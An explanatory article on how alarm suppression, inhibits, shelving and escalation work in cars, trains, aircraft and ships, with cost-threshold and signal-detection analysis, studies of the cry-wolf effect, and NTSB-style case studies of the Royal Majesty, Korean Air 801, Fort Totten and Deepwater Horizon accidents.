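# Alarm Suppression and Escalation Rules in Automated Vehicle and Vessel Control

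## How suppression and escalation rules work

Alarm suppression means delaying, hiding or withholding a warning that an automated system could otherwise give. Escalation is a timed sequence that makes an unanswered warning stronger, sends it to somebody else, or starts an automatic action such as a controlled stop. Cars, trains, aircraft and ships all have both kinds of rules, some in software and some in the procedures that people on board follow.

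Suppression and escalation rules exist because sensors detect far more anomalies than a person can usefully respond to. A needless warning can stop a train between stations or wake an engineer at night, and people may stop paying attention after too many of them. But a missing warning can remove the last chance to prevent an accident. Anyone who sets a temperature limit or a five-second delay is choosing which of these errors to risk more.

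An alert is any signal that tells a person or a supervising system about an abnormal condition, and an alarm is a high-priority alert that requires a timely response. A false alarm is an alert for a condition that is absent. A nuisance alarm may be accurate but calls for no useful action. A missed alarm occurs when a real hazard produces no alert that reaches anyone able to act. *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance for makers of large aeroplanes, separates false and nuisance alerts slightly differently. Under its definitions, a false alert comes from a failure of the alerting system or its sensor, while a nuisance alert comes from a system that works as designed in a situation the design does not fit. Maintenance can fix a faulty sensor, but fixing a nuisance alert usually requires a design change.

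### From sensor reading to alert

A designer might set the temperature sensor in a ship engine's cooling water to trigger an alert at 95°C (the numbers here are invented). If the alert also cleared at 95°C, water hovering around that temperature would set it off repeatedly, which engineers call chattering. One remedy is a deadband, where the alert starts at 95°C but clears only when the water has cooled to 92°C.

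Time delays are another remedy. The OPC Foundation, an industry body, publishes a specification that lets industrial equipment from different makers exchange data. Its chapter *5.8 Alarm model* sets out alarm logic in detail for industrial plants, though the same elements also appear in vehicles and vessels. An on-delay, or confirmation delay, holds back an alert until the signal has stayed beyond the threshold for a set time. An off-delay keeps the alert active for a while after the reading returns to normal, so that a quick relapse does not count as a new event.

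With a ten-second on-delay, an alarm sounds only after a reading has stayed over its limit for ten seconds. This filters out a brief spike from a loose wire, but it also hides a real fault that pushes the reading over the limit for nine seconds at a time, and it delays every alarm for real overheating by ten seconds. That delay hardly matters for cooling water, but even a one-second delay can matter in a car, which travels 18 metres in that time at 65 km/h.

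Even if a reading lasts longer than the delay, the alert may still be blocked by an inhibit, a rule that automatically withholds an alert in a defined state, place or phase of travel. Low oil pressure, for instance, indicates a problem only when the engine is running, so the software blocks that alert whenever the engine is off. The FAA guidance gives three grounds for an inhibit: the crew might create a hazard by reacting to the alert or being distracted by it; the alert might give them nothing they need; or several alerts might stem from one event, so that a single message can replace them. For example, when an aircraft engine shuts down, its generator, hydraulic pump and bleed-air supply also stop, and one "engine shutdown" message can cover them all.

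The OPC model handles such cases with suppression groups. When a group's chosen trigger becomes active, the software hides every alarm in that group. This is meant to prevent an alarm flood, in which alarms arrive too fast for the people on duty to assess. The international alarm standard IEC 62682, as quoted in the OPC Foundation's *E.2 Terms*, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example.

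An inhibit works properly only if the signal indicating the vehicle's state is correct. If a broken switch indicates that a running engine is stopped, the inhibit suppresses the oil-pressure alert while the engineer still needs it. The FAA therefore advises manufacturers to look for single failures that could disable both a system and its alert, and to document tests and analyses showing that delayed or inhibited alerts do not harm safety.

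Alerts that aren't suppressed must also be ranked by priority, and aircraft and ships use separate scales. Under the FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131*, in force since January 2011, a warning requires the crew's immediate awareness and immediate response. A caution requires immediate awareness and a later response, while an advisory requires awareness and may require a later response. Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses.

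### Silencing, shelving and disabling

Once the alert is on the screen, people have several ways to quieten it. The table follows the OPC model.

| Action | Who or what applies it | Effect on the alert | Does the alarm logic keep running? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Operator | Sound stops on every screen; the message stays | Yes |
| Acknowledge | Operator | Marks the alarm as recognised and stops the sound | Yes |
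| Shelve | Operator | Leaves the display temporarily | Yes |
| Inhibit ("suppressed by design") | Software | Stays off the display while a defined state lasts | Yes |
| Take out of service | Maintenance staff | Stays off the display during repair | Yes |
| Disable | System configuration | No alarm comes into being | No |

In the OPC Foundation's *3.1 Terms and definitions*, acknowledging an alarm shows only that the operator has recognised it. A separate step, called confirming, records that somebody has taken corrective action. Prompt acknowledgements in a log are therefore weak evidence that anyone acted on the alarms.

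Operators shelve nuisance alarms to remove them temporarily, but may forget to restore them. The OPC model lets a designer limit how long an alarm stays shelved, after which it returns automatically. The model also requires the software to treat an alarm as unsuppressed after a restart if it cannot determine whether the alarm was suppressed before.

Disabling is the most drastic of these steps. The OPC Foundation's *4.8 Alarms* explains that shelved and suppressed alarms remain fully functional in the background, whereas the software does not process a disabled alarm at all. An investigator can later find out when a shelved alarm became active, but there may be no such record for a disabled one. Current versions of IEC 62682 and the parallel standard ISA 18.2 have dropped the disable function.

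Aviation rules let pilots cancel the sound or flashing of most warnings and cautions once they have acknowledged them. The FAA also requires a way to suppress a faulty alert that interferes with flying. Pilots must not be able to operate it by accident or reflex, and the flight deck must show unmistakably that suppression is on. Pulling a circuit breaker does not qualify as the primary means of suppression. For example, Garmin's *Inhibiting FLTA Alerts*, a manual page for a system that warns of ground ahead, describes how a crew can switch off the terrain voice and visual alerts, after which the message "TER/OBST INHIB" appears in the alert window.

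People can still misuse the switch when a status message is visible. According to AVweb's *FAA Issues Notice Warning Pilots Not To Silence TAWS Alerts*, the FAA has cautioned operators about pilots who inhibit terrain warnings because low flying constantly triggers them. If the weather then worsens and the pilots lose track of where they are, they can fly a working aircraft into the ground.

### When nobody answers

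The simplest form of escalation is to repeat the alarm. In the OPC model, a re-alarm timer starts when the alarm does. If the condition has not returned to normal when the timer runs out, the software reissues the alarm as new. The alarm returns to the top of the list, its sound resumes, and any earlier acknowledgement is cancelled. A counter records the repeats, and designers can use it to raise the alarm's priority or add other signals. A call-out alarm escalates further by paging or telephoning someone away from the console.

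The timer in this scheme depends on the alarm condition, so acknowledging the alarm does not end the escalation. A designer could instead let an acknowledgement end the sequence, which would spare a busy engineer some repeated alarms but would also let a half-asleep engineer stop the escalation with a single press.

Each stage uses up time. IEC 62682 defines the allowable response time as the longest interval between the alarm and a corrective action that still avoids the consequence. Suppose the ship's engine suffers damage ten minutes after the cooling water first passes 95°C. The on-delay takes ten seconds. The first engineer has three minutes to respond before the system calls a second engineer, who needs two minutes to reach the controls. Slowing the engine takes another minute. The total is six minutes and ten seconds, which leaves a margin of nearly four minutes. Repeating the alarm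 for another three minutes before calling the second engineer would cut that margin to 50 seconds. Adding reminders can therefore leave the last person called too little time to act.

### Hiding the alert, withholding the action

Many hazards trigger both a message to a person and an automatic action, such as braking, slowing an engine or shutting a valve. Suppression can affect either one.

If software hides the message but leaves the automatic action in place, an overheating engine still slows down, which protects it. However, the crew may not understand why it slowed and may misjudge what the vessel can do next. If software shows the message but withholds the action, safety depends on a person noticing and responding in time. If it withholds both, that sensor provides no protection.

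Which of these cases applies depends on where the rule sits in the chain. A mute button affects only the sound. A confirmation delay near the sensor, before the two paths divide, holds up both the message and the action. Uber's automated test cars had a one-second delay on emergency braking itself. Disabling an alarm causes a more severe version of the same problem, because it also stops any automatic action that the alarm triggers. Someone who hears only "we turned off the alarm" therefore can't know whether the machine would still have acted.

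### When an alert is worth raising

Let *p* be the probability that a hazard is real, given everything the sensors have registered. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss, and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Raising the alert goes wrong only if the hazard is absent, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. Staying silent goes wrong only if the hazard is real, at an expected cost of *pM*. The alert is worth raising when

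(1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

This is a special case of a result in Elkan (2001), *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, a paper on automated classification. Elkan stresses that it can be right to act as if something is true even when it is probably false. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

Suppose a needless stop costs a vehicle operator $5,000 and an accident costs everyone affected $50 million. An alert is then justified when the probability of an accident exceeds a threshold of 5,000 / 50,005,000, or about 0.0001. If the operator counts only its own loss of $500,000, perhaps because insurers and victims bear the rest, the threshold rises to 5,000 / 505,000, or about 0.0099. With the same sensors and the same road, an accident must now be roughly a hundred times more likely before the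 operator will tolerate a stop. This can happen without anyone being reckless, because the software can be optimal for the costs its owner entered. Controllers that learn from rewards have the same problem.

Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. The simple formula comes close to that mistake because it treats a correct alert as free, although a stop costs $5,000 whether or not the hazard is real. If every stop costs *F* and prevents the accident, the rule becomes *p* > *F*/*M*. The difference is tiny when accidents are this expensive, and the thresholds become exactly 0.0001 and 0.01.

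A more serious gap is that the rule assumes an alert always works. If people respond in time to only a fraction *r* of real alerts, the rule under the original costs becomes *p* > *F* / (*F* + *rM*). At *r* = 0.5, the threshold for the $50 million accident doubles to about 0.0002. *r* may also depend on how many false alarms people have already experienced, an effect that *F* does not include.

### Why most alerts can be false

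Signal detection theory describes a detector by two rates. The hit rate is the share of real hazards that set off an alert, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless situations that do. Because readings from hazards and harmless situations overlap, no alert threshold can separate them perfectly. Lowering the threshold to catch more hazards therefore also raises the false-alarm rate.

Signal detection theory separates the quality of the detector from the choice of threshold. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance in standard deviations between the average readings with and without a hazard. The criterion, *c*, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those averages. If both sets of readings follow normal curves of equal width, then *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations. Tuning the threshold changes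 *c*, but changing *d′* requires better sensors or better processing.

The person hearing an alert most needs to know how likely it is to be real. This probability, called the positive predictive value, depends not only on the hit rate and false-alarm rate but also heavily on the base rate, which is how common the hazard is. Suppose a hazard is present in 1 of every 10,000 checks, and the detector has a 99% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. In a million checks, the detector catches 99 of the 100 hazards, but it also produces 9,999 false alarms from the 999,900 harmless checks. Only 99 of the 10,098 alerts are real, or about 1 in 100.

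Those alerts are still worth raising when the full cost of an accident is counted. Each has a probability of 0.0098 of being real, nearly a hundred times the threshold of 0.0001. For the operator that counts only its own $500,000 of that cost, the threshold is 0.0099, and the same alerts are just below it.

Assuming normal curves, a threshold strict enough to cut this detector's false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% lowers its hit rate to about 82%. The million checks then yield around 100 false alarms, and misses rise from 1 to between 17 and 18. More than half of all alerts are still false. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) likewise observes that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often give mostly false warnings. The change saves about $49 million in needless stops, but the extra misses cost about $825 million in full.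 Only about $8 million of that appears on the operator's own books, so an operator that counts only its own costs would make the change and come out ahead.

In practice, safety engineers tend to set alarm thresholds very low so that they miss as little as possible. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes this as a "fail-safe approach". Whether it makes anyone safer depends on how people respond to alarms after many false ones.

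### How people respond to false alarms

Psychologists call the loss of response to frequent false alarms the cry-wolf effect. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding hand-eye task and interrupted it with alarms of which 25, 50 or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so when half the alarms were true, they answered roughly half. The other 10% or so answered all or none. Getty and colleagues measured response speed and found that people responded quickly when at least 39% of warnings were real, but clearly more slowly when only 25% were.

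The most informative laboratory work is four experiments with 256 participants by Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*. In the first, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They did mental arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system judged containers of product, and they had five seconds to send each container for rework or let it pass. The alarm system had a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.4, which gives a *d′* of 1.09. The experiment varied how often bad containers appeared so that 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the alarms were true. The students learned these figures from practice and a table, and they could not check the containers themselves.

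When 70% or 90% of alarms were true, nearly everyone responded to nearly all of them. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered practically every one.

Students who ignored alarms that were true 10 or 30% of the time were playing the game correctly. A right decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so a false alarm and a miss were equally bad. Setting *F* = *M* in the rule above gives a threshold of 0.5, well above those rates. Ignoring the alarms also left the students more attention for the arithmetic. On a road or a ship's bridge, where a miss can be thousands of times more harmful than a false alarm, the same habit would be disastrous.

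The second experiment differed only in that its 80 students could open a display showing the true state of the container, which took them away from their other work for about eight seconds. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, most students checked nearly every one, and nobody in the two least reliable conditions ignored 90% or more. Students in the 10% condition made correct decisions on 98% of alarms. But they got less of their other work done. In the three conditions where half the alarms or fewer were true, students completed about 61 supply orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment. In a third experiment, with 60 students, the check took about 14 seconds, yet only three students ignored more than 80% of alarms. In the fourth, the heavier workload from an extra task did change the pattern.

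Evidence from vehicle simulators is less consistent. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, had student pilots track a moving target while a cockpit display warned of nearby traffic. As false alerts increased, the pilots complied less and tracked better. For drivers, *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that people ignored warning sounds at both high and low reliability. Its review of earlier work includes simulator studies in which compliance changed little as false alarms varied.

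### Conflict alerts in air traffic control

Evidence from outside the laboratory comes from air traffic control, where software gives controllers a conflict alert when it predicts that two aircraft will come too close. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated from the length of alerts and the controllers' reactions that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in en-route centres were nuisances.

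Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, looked for the cry-wolf effect. They analysed aircraft tracks around 495 conflict alerts to work out which alerts were true and how controllers had responded. Overall, 45% were false, with rates from 28 to 58% across centres. Centres with more false alerts had more alerts without a response, but the researchers found no evidence that controllers there had ignored true alerts or answered them more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the alert software needed no substantial change.

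The most likely reason for the difference is that controllers can look at the radar. They were in a similar position to the students in the second Berlin experiment, but a better one, because they were already watching the traffic before any alert came. In the field data, when a conflict was hard to visualise, controllers relied more on the system to alert them but complied less with its alerts, which supports this explanation.

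The false-alert rates may also have been too low to do much harm. Between 42 and 72% of the alerts were true, a range in which Getty and colleagues had found quick responses even in the laboratory. The American result therefore offers little reassurance about systems with much higher false-alert rates, such as the one in *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), where expert reviewers classed 313 of 315 conflict alerts in West African upper airspace over 11 months as false.

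The stakes also differ. A student loses two points for ignoring a true alarm, while the same mistake by a controller could lead to the loss of two aircraft, and controllers have years of training in not taking that risk. The field study could not separate these influences because it did not assign false-alert rates to centres at random, and centres may also differ in traffic and staffing. For vehicles, the radar explanation matters most, if it is right. Someone who has been watching the road can judge an alert at a glance, but someone who has been reading, or who is ashore with a single camera view, is closer to the students who had no way to check.

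## Inhibited and ignored warnings, 1995 to 2010

The studies of air traffic controllers measured how people respond to warnings that reach them, while accident investigations can also show what happened to warnings that did not. Warnings failed in a different way in each of four accidents between 1995 and 2010. On the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the alarm that the officers relied on never went off. At Guam, the FAA had switched off most of a low-altitude warning system that would have covered Korean Air flight 801. On the Washington Metro, controllers received so many train-detection alarms that they could not be expected to spot the danger. On the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, according to one of its technicians, managers had stopped the general alarm from sounding automatically so that people could sleep.

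The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the first three accidents. Its reports state a probable cause for each accident and list contributing factors separately, which shows how much weight the board gave to a particular alarm setting.

### Royal Majesty, 1995

The Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. An autopilot steered the ship along a programmed track, using positions from a GPS receiver. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to the GPS antenna came loose about 52 minutes after departure. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed, without accounting for sideways drift from wind and current. Over the next day and a half, an east-north-easterly wind carried the ship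 off its track while the bridge displays showed it in the right place. At 22:25 on 10 June it ran onto a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, 17 miles from where the officers thought they were. No one was injured, but repairs and lost revenue cost about $7 million.

The receiver had detected the loss of satellite data and signalled it in four ways. It gave a series of chirps, like those of a wristwatch alarm, lasting one second in all. It showed "SOL" and "DR" on a screen three inches high. It also marked its data as invalid and closed an electronic switch that could have set off a louder external alarm.

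None of these alerted the officers. The officer on watch probably could not hear the chirp from the console, because the receiver was in the chart room behind it. The officers read coordinates off the receiver's small screen every hour to plot the ship's position, but overlooked the letters. The installer had never connected an alarm to the switch.

The autopilot treated an estimated position as a satellite position despite the invalid mark. Raytheon, which made the receiver, assumed that other equipment would check the mark. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, assumed that a GPS receiver without satellite signals would send blank fields or stop sending, so it did not program the autopilot to read the mark. An agreed code for dead reckoning might have exposed the mismatch, but the industry's data standard had none.

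To detect bad positions, the autopilot continuously compared its own dead-reckoning estimate with the receiver's position and sounded a loud alarm if the two differed by more than 200 metres. But once the receiver was dead reckoning too, both estimates came from the same compass and speed log, so they agreed almost perfectly however far the ship had drifted. Changing the 200-metre threshold could not have made the alarm sound.

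A comparison with an independent source could have revealed the drift. The ship also carried a Loran-C receiver, which calculates position from land-based radio signals, and investigators found no sign that it had malfunctioned. A drift of 17 miles in about 33 hours averages half a mile an hour. If the autopilot had compared the two receivers' positions with a limit of two miles, twice the largest disagreement the navigator expected near Bermuda, the alarm would have gone off after about four hours at that average rate.

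The officers had reason to trust the position alarm because it had usually caught GPS trouble before. On earlier trips, when poor reception made the position jump, the alarm had sounded and the letters "SOL" and "DR" had appeared. The NTSB suggested that the officers may have learned to pay little attention to the letters. It described the result as a primary/backup inversion, in which people rely on a backup warning and stop checking the instrument it is supposed to back up.

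An alarm on the ship's echo sounder, which measured the depth of water under the hull, could still have prevented the grounding. The officers normally set it to sound at less than three metres, but in port they set it to zero to stop it sounding continuously. Investigators found it still at zero after the accident. The ship had crossed several areas with much less than three metres of water under the keel, and the NTSB estimated that the usual setting could have alerted the second officer up to 40 minutes before the grounding.

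Zero was a sensible setting at the pier, where it prevented useless alarms. It had no benefit at sea and stayed in place only because nobody changed it back. A time limit, like the one the OPC model allows for shelved alarms, would have restored the alarm without anyone having to remember it. The receiver's automatic switch to dead reckoning, which the cruise line had chosen, was also useful because it let navigation continue through short gaps in satellite reception, but the switch should not have been so quiet.

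The NTSB included deficiencies in the design and implementation of the bridge system, and in the procedures for using it, in the probable cause. It also blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, the cruise line's failure to train them, and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. He had told the master that he had seen a buoy when he had not, and he did nothing when lookouts reported red lights and, later, blue and white water dead ahead. The board listed the depth-alarm setting in its findings as a missed chance to correct the course, but did not include it in the probable cause. It recommended that critical alarms sound continuously until somebody silences them.

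### Korean Air 801, 1997

At 01:42 on 6 August 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 flew into Nimitz Hill, about three miles from the airport at Guam. Of the 254 people on board, 228 died. The glideslope, a radio signal that guides aircraft down at the correct angle, was out of service for reconstruction, so the crew had to descend in steps, staying above each minimum altitude until they passed a set point. The captain went below two of those minimums too early, at night and among rain showers.

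A minimum safe altitude warning system compares an aircraft's current and predicted altitude with safe limits for the terrain below, and alerts an air traffic controller when the aircraft is too low. The NTSB's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000) describes two such systems at Guam. The one for aircraft near the airport raised no alert. The other, for aircraft en route, used a cruder altitude limit and had no audible alarm. It displayed a warning on the radar controller's screen six seconds before the crash, but he was not monitoring the flight.

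The airport system gave no alert because the FAA had restricted its coverage. It originally covered a circle with a radius of 55 nautical miles around the radar. Modified software then inhibited every alert within 54 nautical miles, which left a ring one nautical mile wide, or less than 4% of the original area. The airport and the hill were both deep inside the inhibited area.

The control facility at Guam had submitted this change, and the FAA's regional office had approved it, as a temporary solution to nuisance warnings. When investigators asked for documents explaining the change, the FAA could not give specific reasons for it. The inhibit took effect in February 1995. FAA evaluators noticed it that July but recorded it only as an "informational" item, which required no follow-up. A new version of the software in April 1996 kept the inhibit, and another evaluation in April 1997 did not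 mention it.

The FAA had also been warned about such inhibits. In 1989 an airliner struck transmission cables while approaching Kansas City, inside an area where the FAA had inhibited the same kind of alert. The NTSB asked the FAA to keep these areas as small as possible, and the FAA revised its guidance. The NTSB closed the matter as acceptable in January 1994, the same month the FAA delivered the software that inhibited the alert for almost all of Guam.

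The inhibit reduced nuisance alarms, though it is hard to say by how many. The FAA restored the system with adjusted settings 17 days after the crash, and controllers then had about 18 nuisance alarms a day. At that rate, the inhibit would have spared them around 16,000 in the two and a half years before the accident. Even if the alert for flight 801 had been the only useful one in that time, the alerts would still have been worth raising under the rule set out earlier for weighing missed alerts against needless ones, because losing an airliner is plainly more than 16,000 times as bad as a needless alarm.

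The better objection is that a controller who had heard thousands of needless alarms might not have acted on this one, which required quick action. In a simulation, the uninhibited system gave an alert 64 seconds before impact, as the aircraft descended through 1,700 feet. By then the pilots had switched to the airport tower's radio frequency, and the tower had no working radar display of its own. The radar controller would have had to call the tower controller, who would have had to warn the pilots.

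The NTSB concluded that 64 seconds was enough for all of this, and the recordings give that conclusion some support. The radar controller spent the first eight of those seconds talking to another control centre and later acknowledged one call from another aircraft, but the recordings show no other activity before the crash. An audible alarm would also have drawn his attention back to a flight he had stopped watching.

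It is less certain that the captain would have responded, since he had not reacted properly to a callout from the aircraft's ground-proximity system or to the first officer's challenge. But a warning from the tower would have come from outside the cockpit and might have left more time to climb.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach adequately, and his colleagues' failure to monitor and cross-check him. It listed the FAA's "intentional inhibition" of the warning system, and its failure to manage that system, as contributing factors. The FAA's *Boeing 747-300*, an online account of the crash, repeats this finding but adds that the inhibition was "due to reliability concerns". That is a fair description of the motive but a weaker defence of the inhibition, since the FAA restored full coverage within 17 days of the crash.

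### Fort Totten, 2009

The Washington Metro's automatic train control divides the line into sections called track circuits. Equipment sends an electrical signal through the rails of each section, and the system detects a train when the train's wheels and axles divert that signal. The system then sends speed commands to keep trains apart.

At 4:58 p.m. on 22 June 2009, a Metro train hit the back of another that had stopped near Fort Totten station. The crash destroyed about 63 feet of the moving train's front car, or 84% of its length, according to the NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010). Nine people died, including the operator of the moving train, and 52 were taken to hospital, according to the NTSB.

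Five days before the crash, workers had replaced a component of track circuit B2-304, and its transmitter power had then increased. From then on, the circuit wrongly indicated that its section was vacant, according to an NTSB finding quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *US Safety Board Determines DC Metro Crash Was Failure of Both Track Circuits and Safety Culture*. Train operators did not report a problem, because brief losses of speed commands were common on the Metro.

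On the day of the accident, train 214 was entirely inside the faulty section when the system lost track of it. The train received a speed command of zero and stopped. The NTSB (2010) explained in a letter that the system should have sent commands to keep the next train, 112, a safe distance behind. But the system had no record of a train ahead of 112, so 112 continued toward it.

The control centre's software raised alarms about failing track circuits. IEEE Spectrum reported NTSB figures of about 5,000 false track-occupied alarms and 3,000 false track-vacant alarms every week. That averages about eight every ten minutes, slightly below the ten in ten minutes that IEC 62682 uses to illustrate an alarm flood, but the alarms continued day and night. According to a copy of its findings posted online as *NTSB hearing on Ft Totten*, the board concluded that controllers "could not have been expected"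 to notice the impending collision or warn either operator. It attributed this to the design of the control centre's information system and the number of alarms that the system routinely produced.

A circuit that shows vacant track under a train is more dangerous than one that shows a train on empty track, because it can let another train run into the first, while the opposite fault makes trains stop or slow down unnecessarily. Both kinds of alarm are false as reports of whether a train is there, but they can be accurate signs of a faulty circuit. Ranking the vacant-track alarms higher would have helped controllers somewhat, though there were still 3,000 a week, or about 18 an hour. Metro would have had to repair the circuits to make the alarms useful.

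Managers at Metro gave low priority to malfunctions in the train control system, and track-circuit alarms came to seem minor without anyone having to switch them off. This kept service running without interruption, since Metro could hardly have kept to a timetable while stopping trains for every alarm. It also avoided some maintenance work, at least for a while.

After two near-collisions near Rosslyn station in 2005, Metro developed a test that could identify track circuits that were failing to detect trains. Tyson (2010) reported in the Washington Post that two work crews had been at the Fort Totten site in the five days before the crash and that neither had used the test. If they had, they would have discovered that the circuit there was not detecting trains.

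The NTSB identified the probable cause as the failure of the track-circuit equipment together with Metro's failure to make the test standard throughout the system. In another letter, the NTSB (2010) said that Metro's lack of a safety culture and its failure to maintain and monitor train control contributed. It did not blame the controllers for missing the alarms that resulted from this neglect.

Three weeks after the crash, METRO Magazine (2009) reported that the NTSB had urgently recommended an additional layer of protection, in which Metro would check track-occupancy data in real time and automatically generate an alert when a train disappeared from the data, so that trains could stop or slow down at once. The alert would lead to an action instead of adding another line to a crowded screen. But because the system produced thousands of false track-vacant alarms a week, such an alert could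 also have stopped trains constantly. Metro would have needed a good way to distinguish a vanished train from a routine fault, or far fewer faults.

### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

Deepwater Horizon was a floating drilling rig that Transocean owned and operated in the Gulf of Mexico under contract to BP. On 20 April 2010, flammable gas spread over its deck and exploded. Eleven crew members died, and the rig sank two days later. The Interior Department's offshore regulator and the U.S. Coast Guard (2011) jointly investigated the disaster.

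Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, testified to investigators in July 2010 that he had found the general alarm, which warns everyone on board, in "inhibited" mode about a year earlier (Los Angeles Times, *Safety systems were bypassed, rig worker says*, 2010). In this mode, the control panel would still indicate a problem, but the alarm would not sound throughout the rig. Williams said he was told that everyone from the offshore installation manager down wanted to avoid false alarms at night. Claims Journal (2010) quotes him as saying that managers "did not want people woke up at three o'clock in the morning". He said he had complained repeatedly, most recently three days before the explosion.

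Transocean disputed that this was unsafe. In a statement quoted in Fox News' *Rig worker fire alarm system on Gulf rig disabled before oil spill*, the company said that the rig had hundreds of individual fire and gas alarms, all tested, in good condition and monitored from the bridge. It said that a person on the bridge controlled the general alarm and sounded it "only when conditions require". It also said that alarms covering separate zones were common on rigs and vessels, that the arrangement was not an oversight or done for convenience, and that too many false alarms can be a safety risk.

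The company also released evidence, summarised in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled*. Crew members had said in statements that they heard alarms, and an inspection in April had found no gas detectors faulty or inhibited, apart from those being serviced.

These accounts conflict less than they appear to, because Williams was describing the link between the control panel and the general alarm, while the inspection finding concerned the detectors. Every detector could have worked even if the general alarm sounded only when somebody pressed a button. Crew members could also have heard local alarms, or a general alarm that somebody had sounded by hand. Both sides described a system in which a person on the bridge decided whether to sound the general alarm. They disagreed about whether this was a normal design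 or a dangerous workaround.

The wording of the news coverage made the dispute harder to follow. PBS NewsHour's *Oil Rig Alarm System Was Disabled Before Explosion, Technician Says* (2010) reported that the fire and gas alarm system had been disabled for a year. By Williams's own description, the system still detected hazards and displayed them on the panel, so in the terms used earlier, the rig-wide alert was suppressed but the alarm was not disabled. The distinction matters because a person at the panel could still have acted. Suppressing the alert also puts a heavy burden on that person, who may be looking at many alarms at once and knows that a mistake will wake everybody.

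The setting also helped people sleep on a rig that worked around the clock, and people woken by false alarms every few nights may be slower to get up for a real one. But the same setting applied to both a small fault in one compartment and gas across the whole deck.

The Coast Guard's investigators wrote that the failure to prevent a blowout at the well set events in motion, and that they had also found "numerous systems deficiencies", in a passage quoted in gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW* (2011). A general alarm could have given people more time to get away, but it could not have stopped the blowout. The testimony about the alarm's setting does not establish whether that time would have saved any of the eleven people who died.

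Managers also had an option between waking everyone for each detector and leaving the decision entirely to the bridge. The panel could have alerted the bridge first, then sounded the general alarm automatically if nobody there dealt with the alert within a minute or two. If detectors went off in several zones at once, the general alarm could have sounded immediately. Most single false alarms would then have disturbed only the person on watch, and the rest of the rig would still have been warned if that officer was busy or hesitated.

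## Ship alarm rules and alarm overload, 2002 to 2026

Ships already have a staged alarm for one hazard, an officer who falls asleep or collapses while in charge of the bridge. This watch alarm, formally the bridge navigational watch alarm system (BNWAS), requires the officer to press a button every few minutes and calls other people if nobody does. The same kind of staged alarm could have helped on Deepwater Horizon. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a standard for watch alarms in 2002 and a broader one for all bridge alerts in 2010.

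Neither standard governs the engine control room, which can have far more alarms. On the cruise ship Viking Sky, about 200 alarms went off one morning in 2019. Engineers acknowledged several that warned of low oil but added no oil. A few hours later, the ship lost propulsion in a storm and came within a ship's length of running aground.

### The watch alarm, step by step

Under IMO's *Performance Standards for a Bridge Navigational Watch Alarm System (BNWAS)* (2002), the watch alarm stays silent for a dormant period of 3 to 12 minutes, which only the master can set. Pressing a reset button during that time restarts the period. If nobody presses it, the system goes through the stages below. The last column assumes a dormant period of 12 minutes.

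| Stage | What happens | Delay after the previous step | Time since the last reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | A light flashes on the bridge | None | 12 min |
| First | An alarm also sounds on the bridge | 15 s | 12 min 15 s |
| Second | An alarm sounds where the backup officer or master is | 15 s | 12 min 30 s |
| Third | An alarm sounds where other crew able to help are | 90 s | 14 min |

On larger ships, the installer can extend the 90 seconds to up to three minutes to give the master or backup officer time to reach the bridge. On ships that do not carry passengers, the second stage may call everyone at once, and the installer can then leave out the third. The remote alarms must be loud enough to wake people, while the bridge alarm should alert the officer without startling them.

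The 30 seconds between the flashing light and the second stage give an officer who is merely busy time to press the button before the alarm wakes the master. The dormant period adds a much longer delay. If an officer collapses just after a reset and the dormant period is 12 minutes, a ship travelling at 15 knots covers about 3.1 nautical miles before anyone else hears an alarm. A three-minute dormant period cuts the distance to about 0.9 nautical miles, but the officer may then have to press the button 20 times an hour.

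The standard makes the system harder to defeat by allowing reset buttons only in places with a proper lookout, requiring tamper-proof equipment, and preventing a held button from extending the dormant period. But a single press still resets the alarm, and it shows only that somebody is there. IMO also accepts reset signals from other bridge equipment that can register the officer's activity, which saves needless presses. A watch alarm would not have helped the Royal Majesty, whose officers were awake and plotting the wrong position every hour.

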